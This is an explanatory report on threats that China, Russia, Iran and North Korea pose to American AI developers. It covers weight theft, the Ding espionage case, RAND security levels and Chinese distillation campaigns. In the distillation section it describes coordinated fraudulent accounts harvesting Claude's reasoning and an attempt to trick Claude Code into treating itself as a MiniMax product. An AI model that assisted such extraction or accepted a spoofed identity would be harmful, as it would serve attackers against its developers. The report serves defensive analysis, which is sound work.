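# Threats from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea to American AI development

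## The four states and what they could take, damage or misuse

The United States government names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as adversaries more often than any other states, and each threatens American work on artificial intelligence (AI) differently. China mainly wants to acquire the technology. North Korea wants to earn money from it. Russia spies on it and tries to distort what AI systems tell their users. Iran, against which the United States began a military campaign at the end of February 2026, has attacked buildings that house it. Judging how serious this is requires some knowledge of what AI companies own, what counts as a threat, and how people find out which government was behind an operation.

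### What an AI developer has

The AI at issue is general-purpose, meaning one model can write text and computer code and operate other software. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build many of the frontier models, which are the most capable models at any given time.

A model is a neural network, a very large web of simple calculating units. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. In training, a computer runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of development. Staff first collect and clean the training data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, the model then works through billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands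 of specialised chips. The resulting model has broad knowledge but needs refining, so the developer moves on to post-training, which includes rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. This stage needs less computing but a lot of human labour. Gathering the data, chips and staff to build a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

After training, the developer loads the finished weights onto chips in a data centre, where the model answers customers' questions. Customers usually reach the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets one company's software send questions to another company's model. They receive the model's answers without seeing its weights. Some developers instead release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Running a model now takes more computing power because newer "reasoning"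 models write out intermediate steps before they answer.

A rival state might want several things from an American AI company, starting with the weights, the file that contains the finished model. Whoever copies the file can run the model on their own chips without having paid for the training. They can also strip out the safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copy. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) puts the investment behind model weights at billions of dollars, a figure that presumably includes years of research as well as the cost of building one system. The AI experts consulted for the paper consistently reported that states were actively targeting American AI. General testimony is weaker evidence than a documented case, and three members of the team disclosed that they work for Irregular, a company that sells security services to AI laboratories.

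Research secrets are the unpublished methods, code and chip designs that make training cheaper or models better. A stolen method remains useful for building later models, while stolen weights go out of date as better models appear. Such methods have probably become more valuable lately because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training techniques and from using more computing power when a model runs, and less from making models larger.

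Computing power means chips and the data centres around them. Unlike model weights, chips can't be copied over a network, so a state that lacks them has to make, buy, rent or smuggle them. A state that wants to hurt an American company can destroy its chips, which the company then no longer has, whereas a company whose weights leak still has the weights and loses only its advantage. Training data is valuable too, but it may matter more to an attacker as a way to influence a model, since anyone who publishes on the internet can try to affect what the model learns. Staff are also a target because they know a company's methods and hold passwords to its systems. An insider is someone with legitimate access who misuses it, by choice or under pressure.

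### What counts as a threat

Cold War analysts judged the Soviet threat by what Moscow could do and what it meant to do. NCSC's *A Capabilities-Driven Framework for Threat Mitigation* (2022), guidance from the American government's counterintelligence centre, still describes adversarial threat as intent and capability. SANS's *Security Intelligence Introduction pt 2*, written for network defenders, adds opportunity, and compares the three parts to the means, motive and opportunity of a criminal investigation. Opportunity matters for AI because a state with excellent hackers and a strong wish to own a frontier model still can't steal it if the weights sit on machines it cannot reach. Intent matters just as much. British intelligence could probably break into an American AI company, but it has no known wish to, so it isn't considered a threat.

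A vulnerability is a weakness in a system or procedure that a threat source could exploit, according to a definition reproduced in the glossary of InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records. A badly guarded server is a vulnerability whether or not any state has noticed it. So is a careless employee who has access but means no harm. Vulnerabilities are the part of the problem a company can do most about, since it cannot change what Beijing or Pyongyang wants. Fixing one is seldom enough, though. NCSC warns that sophisticated attackers combine physical intrusion, hacking and insiders, and switch between them.

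Ordinary competition is harder to separate from a threat. Suppose a Chinese company hires good engineers, buys its chips legally, trains on data it has a right to use, and releases a model that beats every American one. American companies lose customers and the United States loses some of its lead. The Chinese company had the capability, intent and opportunity to win, so it would count as a threat on the three-part test alone. The test therefore also has to specify what a threat is able and intends to do. For American AI development, that means taking, damaging or misusing what American developers have, without permission, or getting round the laws that protect it. The company in the example did none of that, so it is a competitor. If it had trained on smuggled chips or copied code, it would be a threat regardless of how good its model was.

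American officials often use "threat" in a wider sense. The *Annual Threat Assessment* of March 2026, the yearly public report of the American intelligence agencies, counts other powers' "robust progress in AI" as a challenge to American competitiveness and security advantages, without suggesting that the progress is unlawful (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026). A government has good reason to track such progress, but it is a poor ground for accusing a company of wrongdoing.

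### Who acts, and how anyone knows

Operations vary in how closely a government is involved. *Beyond Attribution* (Healey, 2012) proposed a spectrum of state responsibility for cyber attacks, and TaoSecurity's *Spectrum of State Responsibility* (2012) describes it as running from "state-prohibited" to "state-integrated". Three positions on the spectrum matter most for AI. A government may direct an operation, using its own officers or people under its orders. It may tolerate one, as when police leave a gang of hackers alone because the gang robs only foreigners. Or it may benefit when a private party acts entirely for its own reasons, as when a smuggler sells chips for profit and the buyer's country gains computing power. The term "state actor" fits a government body or a group working under its direction, but not a criminal whom a government merely tolerates.

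International law strictly limits when a state is responsible for a cyber operation. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Chinese and European lawyers, sets out the rules. A state is responsible for its own organs, even when an officer exceeds orders, but not for an officer who hacks purely for private gain. It is responsible for private hackers if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Most courts and scholars take control to mean control of the specific operation from start to finish, including the power to stop it. Giving hackers money or tools, sheltering them, tolerating what they do or passively benefiting from it is not enough. A minority of lawyers would accept a looser test for organised groups, requiring only that the state supports the group and helps to plan or coordinate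 its activities. Chen, Coco and colleagues judged it premature to call that the law for cyber operations.

Healey wanted policymakers to worry less about "who did it?", arguing that "who is to blame?" can matter more to them and that states should answer for major attacks that start on their territory or that their citizens carry out. That would make it easier for a government to choose a response, but it would also treat chip smugglers and intelligence officers alike. Arresting smugglers and closing their front companies may deal with smuggling, while intelligence officers probably call for pressure on the government that sent them.

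Attribution is the judgment of who carried out an operation and how sure that judgment is. In a paper for the Hoover Institution, Herbert Lin distinguishes between identifying the machine, the person operating it and the party ultimately responsible, and notes that some doubt remains at every level. According to *Bumpy Road to a Meaningful International Law of Cyber Attribution*, the most advanced states can now identify the machines without much difficulty, but assigning legal responsibility to people, organisations or states remains hard. To establish responsibility, analysts combine forensic traces with intercepted communications, human sources, history and current politics.

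Outsiders see little of the evidence governments use to attribute cyber operations. Among the governments that have published their views on the law, Chen and colleagues found none that accepts a legal duty to disclose it. On 7 October 2016, two American agencies announced that the intelligence services were confident that Russia was responsible for the hack of the Democratic National Committee. *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0* records that their statement gave no evidence. That was fairly typical, since *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, by the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, found that governments only sometimes mention evidence when they name a culprit, and give a level of confidence in only a few cases.

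Intelligence agencies have a real reason to withhold evidence, because publishing an intercept warns the other side to change its habits. Companies also have reasons, since admitting a theft may alarm customers and investors. The Chinese members of the legal team object that accusing a state without showing the evidence makes false accusations more likely, which is a serious objection whoever makes it. Claims about the four states therefore vary a good deal in strength. An indictment that sets out dates and messages is stronger evidence than a single sentence in a threat assessment. Where nothing is public, a theft may have gone undetected or undisclosed, but outsiders can't count it as known.

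### The four states

ODNI's 2026 threat assessment is the obvious starting point for what each state wants. It was released on 18 March (Wang, 2026, *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment*) and uses information up to 14 March. It comes from one side of the rivalry and gives conclusions without the underlying intelligence. Critics at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, complained that it understates cyber risks and does not name specific threat actors, according to OODA Loop's *Why Restraint Defines the 2026 Threat Assessment*. Its AI pages name only China among the four states, and its cyber pages cover government, private-sector and infrastructure networks without singling out AI developers. The assessment is therefore useful on the states' capability and intent but has little on their opportunities.

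U.S. intelligence agencies judge that China is the most capable competitor in AI and aims to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030. They cite its large pool of talent, extensive data, government funding and growing foreign partnerships. Its AI industry is already strong, and DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes Qwen) and Moonshot (which makes Kimi) all build well-known general-purpose models. Advanced chips are its weak point, and Beijing is trying to depend less on the United States for them. The agencies also call China the most active and persistent cyber threat to American networks, but they note that Beijing prioritizes a stable economic relationship with Washington. The People's Liberation Army and the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, run most of the hacking, and the ministry also hires private contractors.

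Russia wants to rank as an equal of the other great powers and to regain its sphere of influence in the former Soviet Union. The agencies describe a persistent and advanced threat of cyber attack and espionage, along with disinformation and sabotage in which Moscow often hides and denies its role. Russia's main AI companies are the state-controlled bank Sber and the internet company Yandex. Neither makes a frontier model, and sanctions and export controls restrict what they can buy. The relevant Russian services are the Main Directorate, or GRU, which is military intelligence; the SVR, which spies abroad; and the FSB, the domestic security service, which also hacks foreign targets.

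When the assessment came out, Iran was fighting the United States and Israel, and the agencies were unsure that its government would survive. They expected it to retaliate with what it had left, including ballistic missiles and drones. They rated its hackers below those of China and Russia, with successes mainly against poorly defended targets and weaker opponents such as Albania. During a twelve-day war in 2025, Iran struggled to defend itself against Israeli cyber attacks. It still intends to carry out its own, and on 11 March 2026 a group linked to Iran claimed to have erased 200,000 systems at an American medical technology company. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and the Ministry of Intelligence direct most of Iran's cyber operations, and sympathetic hackers abroad carry out less skilled ones. Iran has capable AI researchers, but sanctions cut it off from most advanced chips and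 it builds no frontier model.

North Korea needs money to get round sanctions and pay for weapons. The U.S. Intelligence Community estimates that cryptocurrency thefts and other financial crimes bring in at least $1 billion a year. Director of National Intelligence Gabbard (2026) told a House committee in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* that cryptocurrency thefts alone probably brought in $2 billion in 2025. The country has no AI industry that competes abroad. Its hackers, many of them under the military intelligence service long known as the Reconnaissance General Bureau, also steal information to fill gaps in its weapons programmes. North Korean IT workers with falsified credentials take jobs at companies that do not know whom they have hired. The agencies point out that this inside access endangers even targets with strong defences, which may well include AI laboratories.

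The four cooperate with one another only selectively, and between them they pose seven kinds of threat to American AI:

- theft of model weights or research secrets, by hacking or through an insider;
- distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, where the owner of the second has not agreed to it;
- evasion of chip controls, the American rules that require a government licence to send certain chips abroad;
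- false employment, in which workers hide who they are in order to earn wages or gain access;
- tampering, for instance by planting material in training data to change how a model behaves;
- physical attack on data centres;
- misuse of American models for hacking and propaganda, often by people who have signed up as ordinary customers.

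## Chinese theft of model weights and research secrets

China has reasons to want both model weights and research secrets, but a thief gets something different from each, and a company has to guard them differently.

### What a thief gets

Stolen weights are useful immediately but become outdated, while a stolen training method is useful only once the thief applies it to later models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, illustrates this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgments of its answers. A company that stole the technique before its inventors published it would have had no new model to run, but it could have made all its later models much more useful.

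Better methods can also make up for a shortage of chips. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power that a language model needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months because of better algorithms, according to an estimate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. At that pace, a company that stole two years' worth of methods could reach the same performance with an eighth of the computing power. This is attractive to China, whose weak point is advanced chips. The thief still needs engineers who can make the methods work, and a method stops being an advantage once rivals discover it themselves or somebody publishes it.

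Research secrets are also harder to protect than weights. A company can keep its weights on a limited number of servers and forbid copies on laptops, but its methods are in code, documents, chat messages and the heads of its staff. Some of the most valuable methods fit into a few sentences. Participants in RAND's workshop thought that even the attention mechanism, the idea at the core of modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. The two kinds of theft overlap, since weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them.

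### The case of Linwei Ding

The best-documented case linked to China involved research secrets, not model weights. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described the supercomputers Google uses to train and run its models, including its custom AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a network card it designed, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine.

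According to California Insider's account of the indictment, he pasted text from Google's files into the Apple Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them. In June 2022 the head of a Beijing company called Rongshu offered him a job as chief technology officer, at 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month plus a bonus and stock. In 2023 he founded his own AI company, Shanghai Zhisuan, and ran it while Google still employed him. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

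That November he pitched the company in Beijing at an event held by MiraclePlus, a prestigious Chinese investment firm (The Wire China, 2026). He also applied to a Shanghai "talent plan", a government scheme that encourages people to bring their skills to China, and wrote that he would help the country reach an international level in computing power. In December, less than two weeks before he resigned from Google, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

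The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two crimes that prosecutors can charge in such cases. Theft of trade secrets, under section 1832 of the federal criminal code, means taking valuable information that its owner has tried to keep secret, to benefit someone other than the owner. Economic espionage, under section 1831, requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent acting for one. It carries up to fifteen years in prison per count, compared with ten for theft of trade secrets.

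Prosecutors indicted Ding in March 2024 and later expanded the case to seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. He asked the court to dismiss the espionage charges because no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Courthouse News reported that Judge Vince Chhabria refused because the law has no such requirement. At trial the defence argued that the documents were not trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*. In January 2026 the jury convicted him on all fourteen counts. An FBI official said that Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government" and called the verdict the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

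Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that on 20 August, less than seven months after Ding's conviction, Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand. Chhabria wrote that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China had links to the government, or that Ding meant to give secrets to anyone in it. The evidence suggested only that by the last months of 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", he wrote, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Ding had copied the files to his cloud account long before then.

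On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The theft counts carried a combined maximum of seventy years. He is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

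The acquittal is a strong reason to doubt that Beijing directed the theft. Prosecutors had to prove only that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, whether or not any official ordered it or knew about it. The judge found that no rational jury could conclude this beyond a reasonable doubt. An official might still have been involved without leaving evidence, but judging by the public evidence, this was a private theft for profit from which the Chinese state might have gained. The state did supply an incentive through its talent plans, since an engineer can see without being told that a rival's know-how would strengthen an application. A company that watches only for Chinese intelligence officers would miss someone like Ding.

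The United States can impose sanctions in such cases without proving a link to a government. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reported that the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three investment vehicles connected with MiraclePlus in October 2026. It used a law, in force since January 2023, that requires sanctions on foreigners who commit or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of the five entities' shares or bonds. Losing American money could harm a firm that invests in start-ups more than Ding's sentence harms him, yet the State Department can impose sanctions without first proving its case to a jury.

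### RAND's five security levels

A government can commit far more resources to a theft than Ding, who was one employee with a laptop. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, RAND, 2024) provides the five-level scale usually used to measure what attacks a company can withstand. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker, defined by roughly how many people and how much time and money it can put into a single operation.

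| Level | Attackers it should stop | Size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person for several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person for several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals for several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access and far fewer resources |
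| 4 | Leading state hacking groups on standard operations | A hundred specialists for a year, up to $10 million, with state help such as intercepted communications |
| 5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | A thousand specialists for years, up to $1 billion, with access built up over decades |

RAND says a company at security levels 1 to 4 can "likely" stop most of the attacks its level is meant to withstand, but a company at level 5 could only "plausibly" claim to do so.

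The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most against the Chinese threat. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each carry out more than a hundred level-4 operations a year. Only a few American companies build frontier models, so a country with that capacity could attack each of them several times a year without making AI its top priority. A company at level 3 is therefore exposed to attacks that China could carry out routinely.

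The levels are rough because they are based on experts' judgments about which combinations of measures would stop which attackers. They also apply to one asset at a time. The July 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added a parallel scale for research secrets, with the same five classes of attacker but different protections. A company might reasonably hold its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2 if it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights. The study lists 44 methods of attack, six of them specific to research secrets, such as drawing a researcher out in conversation or reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The study's twenty experts repeatedly ranked human sources as their top concern, above hacking.

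Several measures at level 3 of the new scale would have made Ding's theft harder, including controls on copying and pasting, software that looks for sensitive data leaving the network, and monitoring for unusual behaviour by staff. The study also recommends dividing research into compartments so that one dishonest employee can't take all of it. This is awkward in AI research, however, because people often need to combine ideas from different teams.

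Work on the fifth level has only recently moved from description to planning. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), developed with frontier laboratories, government partners and security experts, starts with measures that need years of preparation, such as constructing buildings and procuring hardware. This order makes sense because a company that waits for proof of a top-priority attack before building a suitable data centre will be years too late. Later versions are meant to map existing government requirements for classified systems onto the standard.

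Better hardware might eventually make some of this easier. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked two hardware projects among the ten most important in AI security. One is confidential computing, in which a chip keeps weights and data inside a protected area while it works on them. The other is a tamper-resistant module built to hold weights. They ranked a national strategy for deterring state theft and sabotage above both, which suggests they don't expect companies to solve the problem with engineering alone.

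### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, summarised the findings as showing that their defences may be good enough against criminals but could fail against skilled government hackers. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that the companies were "not even fully" at level 3, well below what stopping China would require.

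The rating combines many measures into one number, and a company can do well on some and badly on others. It also measures protection, so it isn't evidence of a breach. Still, Anthropic had already acknowledged in its August risk report that its security was not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or against government-backed hackers using advanced techniques. A company has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness, so this admission is probably better evidence than an outside critic's opinion.

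Theft of model weights has also become more dangerous. American officials disclosed that both companies had developed software that could break certain encryption standards protecting financial systems, communications and national security information. If a model has this kind of ability, anyone who steals its weights gains it too.

Moving to a higher security level would have drawbacks, mostly lost speed. Rosen listed cutting systems off from outside networks, tighter control of suppliers and less access for employees, all of which could slow the development of new models. For research secrets, RAND's level 4 requirements ban wireless internet in secure facilities and AI coding assistants that run on someone else's computers. They also call for frequent hardware replacement and strict rules on foreign travel. At level 5, all work on the protected methods must happen at approved sites, some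 staff may have to live there, and managers can make no exceptions even when a system breaks down.

RAND's experts mostly agreed that the need for strong security is real and that it costs a lot, but they disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets are worth the disruption. Specialists in ordinary cybersecurity also doubted that measures such as soundproofing and shielding against stray radio signals were worth the money, while former intelligence officers mostly considered them essential against a state.

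A developer that accepts slower research to reach level 4 may lose customers to a rival that stays at level 3, and part of the benefit goes to the country rather than the developer. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that the laboratories could do much more and "should frankly be required to". A common requirement would at least remove the competitive disadvantage against American rivals, though not against Chinese ones. Rosen also wants the government to share classified threat assessments and its own security expertise.

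### Slowing a thief down

One cheaper defence is to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the model weights, which works because the files are so large. Anthropic announced controls of this kind in May 2025. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. At 10 megabytes a second, copying it out takes about 28 hours, so an intruder who starts on Friday evening can finish over the weekend. At 100 kilobytes a second, the same copy takes about 116 days. That gives security staff much longer to notice the theft, and the developer may well have a better model by the time the copy is complete.

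The limit has to be high enough to serve paying customers. A thousand-word answer in English takes up roughly 6 kilobytes, so 100 kilobytes a second allows about 16 such answers a second, and a popular service sends many more. In practice a company would have to set a separate limit for each group of machines. A thief who controlled ten groups could take a different part of the file from each and finish in under 12 days. Storing each weight in half a byte would halve that time, though it would lower the model's quality somewhat.

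A speed limit also doesn't stop someone with physical access from walking out with a storage device, or an administrator with enough authority from raising the limit or switching off the alarm. If a less well-guarded copy exists elsewhere, for instance at a cloud provider, a thief can steal that one instead. The limit doesn't prevent distillation either, because distillation needs only a model's answers.

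Limiting the rate at which data can leave a network is almost useless for protecting research secrets. If each of Ding's two thousand pages took up 100 kilobytes as a PDF, the whole collection would be 200 megabytes and could be sent in about 33 minutes under the slower limit. Researchers can also explain some ideas in conversation, without sending any data over the network.

### Whether China already has American weights

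Chinese attempts to steal model weights are very likely, given China's hacking ability, its ambition to lead the world in AI, the weaknesses in companies' defences and the testimony that Gekker and colleagues gathered. But this evidence doesn't show that any attempt has succeeded, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025. The two most prominent developments since then don't confirm one either. Ding took material about chips and software, and the December 2026 reviews concerned how well two companies protect their models.

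The lack of a confirmed case is fairly weak evidence that no theft has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and a skilled intruder deletes the traces. Companies also don't always report the breaches they find. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their technology, and the public learned of it only when the New York Times reported it in July 2024.

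Stolen model weights are easier to detect when the thief uses them publicly. A Chinese company that sold a stolen model to the public would risk detection, because the American developer could query the model and look for behavior typical of its own. If the company released the weights, the developer could compare them directly with its own. An intelligence agency could run the model on its own chips for hacking and give outsiders nothing to compare. The public record is therefore stronger evidence against open commercial use of stolen weights than against secret use by the state.

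A company with enough hardware and good researchers can build a strong model without stealing one, so the quality of Chinese models doesn't prove theft. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models came close to leading American ones on several tests with about a tenth of the computing power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute this at least partly to better algorithms, many of which DeepSeek described in its own technical reports. They also point out that DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million covered only the final run, while outside analysts estimate that it spent well over $500 million on hardware.

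There is good evidence that China is trying to steal model weights. The claim that it has succeeded is plausible but unproven. The case for stronger security doesn't depend on whether any theft has succeeded, because companies know that a capable state could overcome their defences.

Less is public about other states. In January 2024 Microsoft, a large AI developer, disclosed that hackers from Russia's SVR had read the email of some of its senior staff. It said the hackers had first looked for what the company knew about them, and in March it added that they had also reached some of its source code. This was a serious intrusion by a capable service, but Microsoft did not report that the hackers took any AI models. In the OpenAI case, executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

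## Chinese copying of American models through distillation

A company can gain a lot from an American model by asking it questions, as any customer does, and training its own model on the answers. This method, called distillation, doesn't require breaking into anything. Engineers call the American model the teacher and the company's model the student. In 2026 American officials accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale. Good evidence supports parts of the accusation, but the government's most detailed account contains inconsistent dates.

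### How distillation works

The company starts by choosing a skill, such as data analysis, and preparing thousands of questions that require it. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) includes an approximation of one such prompt, which tells Claude, Anthropic's model, to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. Any analyst might type that, but it becomes suspicious when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

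A program then sends the questions and stores the answers. The company wants the teacher's reasoning as well as its conclusions, because a student trained only on the final answers to maths problems learns little about solving new ones. This is partly why developers restrict access to their models' raw reasoning. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. A student can still learn from this reconstruction, even though it isn't a record of how Claude reached the answer.

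Next, engineers filter what they have collected. They can test code by running it and check maths against known solutions, but essays are harder to judge. OpenAI told a House committee, in a letter quoted by Computer Weekly, that Chinese groups now combine generating data, cleaning it at scale and training on preferences, which are judgments about which of two answers is better.

In the simplest kind of training, the student model is given a question and predicts the teacher model's answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The penalty for each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the student assigned to it, which is about 0.1 for a probability of 90% and about 2.3 for 10%. The computer adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total penalty. In the 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean that gave distillation its name, the student was also trained on the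 probability the teacher assigned to each alternative. An outside customer usually gets only the text, so the student learns less from each answer.

The teacher can also score several of the student's answers against a list of criteria, and training then makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Anthropic found DeepSeek using Claude to grade answers in this way. Because the student trains on its own answers, it could in principle become better than its teacher at some tasks, which is harder to achieve by imitation alone.

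### When distillation breaks the rules

Much distillation is legitimate. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. They can also distil another company's open-weight model if its licence allows this. Thinking Machines, an American company, used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 to generate some of its early post-training data, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026).

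The leading American services generally forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. A Chinese company that opens accounts under false details and trains a competing model on the answers breaks both rules. This may also be fraud, but it isn't theft of the weights. Stealing the weights would give the company the whole model, including abilities nobody has thought to ask about, whereas distillation gives it only an imitation in the areas it asked about. The company also needs its own pre-trained model and chips to distil.

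### What American developers reported

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI said it had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees developing ways around its access restrictions. It also said the employees had written code to collect answers for distillation, as quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*.

Eleven days later Anthropic publicly attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot (over 3.4 million) and DeepSeek (over 150,000). MiniMax and Moonshot concentrated on coding and on agentic skills, meaning the ability to carry out multi-step tasks using software tools. DeepSeek concentrated on reasoning, and also had Claude write answers about dissidents and party leaders that would pass Chinese censorship, probably to train its own models to steer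 conversations away from such topics.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

The largest campaign came later. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reports that Anthropic, in a letter to senators dated 10 June, accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of conducting more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 a day per account, which a busy programmer could match, so a developer that looks at each account separately would notice very little.

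These figures come from the companies' own logs, so they are probably a good guide to the amount of traffic. It is harder for outsiders to check who was behind it. Anthropic said it had high confidence in its attribution, based on network addresses, account data and reports from other companies, and it traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers, but it has not published the underlying records. Its logs also don't record what a Chinese company did with an answer after receiving it. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, since it competes with these companies and campaigns for tighter export controls.

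### The September 2026 advisory

In a joint cybersecurity advisory on 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI officially accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. Some of the details about Z.AI below come from SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

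| Company | American models it questioned | Skills it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok | Reasoning, legal work, writing, agentic tasks |
| Moonshot AI | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok | Software engineering, maths |
| Alibaba | Claude, GPT | Software engineering, customer service, creating images and characters |
| MiniMax | Claude, Gemini | Step-by-step reasoning, software engineering |
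| StepFun | Claude, GPT | Coding, agentic tasks |
| Z.AI | Claude, GPT | Step-by-step reasoning |

The companies often bought access through a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations", which pass questions to the American service and obscure who is asking. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

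The agencies judged that the Chinese government likely knew about the campaigns. SecureWorld pointed out that the agencies presented no direct evidence that the state had directed or coordinated the campaigns. Their judgment is an inference about what the government knew, not about whether it controlled them.

### Whether the dates fit

According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Most of the twelve did not exist when DeepSeek first released V3, on 26 December 2024, or R1, on 20 January 2025. Anthropic released Claude 3.7, the oldest Claude model on the list, in February 2025. GPT-5 followed on 7 August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September, which is later than the period the advisory gives.

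DeepSeek later released updated versions under the same names, and these could have used more of the listed models.

| DeepSeek version | Release date | Listed models that were already available |
|---|---|---|
| V3 and R1, original versions | December 2024 and January 2025 | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| V3-0324 | 24 March 2025 | Claude 3.7 as well |
| R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 previews as well; Claude Sonnet 4 for only six days |
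| V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | Grok 4 as well; GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 for about two weeks |
| V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as well |

Two names on the list, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't exactly match any OpenAI product. The first may mean GPT-4o mini, which came out in July 2024 and so could have contributed to the original versions. The second probably means GPT-4.1 nano, which came out in April 2025.

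The list therefore makes sense only if "V3" includes V3.2 and the campaign continued into the autumn of 2025. That is quite possible, and the advisory's careless dating wouldn't make its claim of copying wrong. But the list offers little evidence about how DeepSeek made the original R1, the model that alarmed Washington and investors. Of the listed models, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps GPT-4o mini came out early enough to have been used for R1, and none of them was a reasoning model. OpenAI's reasoning model at the time, o1, isn't on the list.

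Yusuf Mahmood, in testimony to the House committee, described R1 as the product of a distillation attack and noted that DeepSeek's paper describes using external data. But external data need not come from an American model. When Nature published the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers denied training R1 on reasoning examples copied from OpenAI, but acknowledged that web pages in the underlying model's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

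The agencies' list for Moonshot mixes permitted sources with forbidden ones. It includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a licence letting anyone use it for almost any purpose, so distilling it breaks no terms of service.

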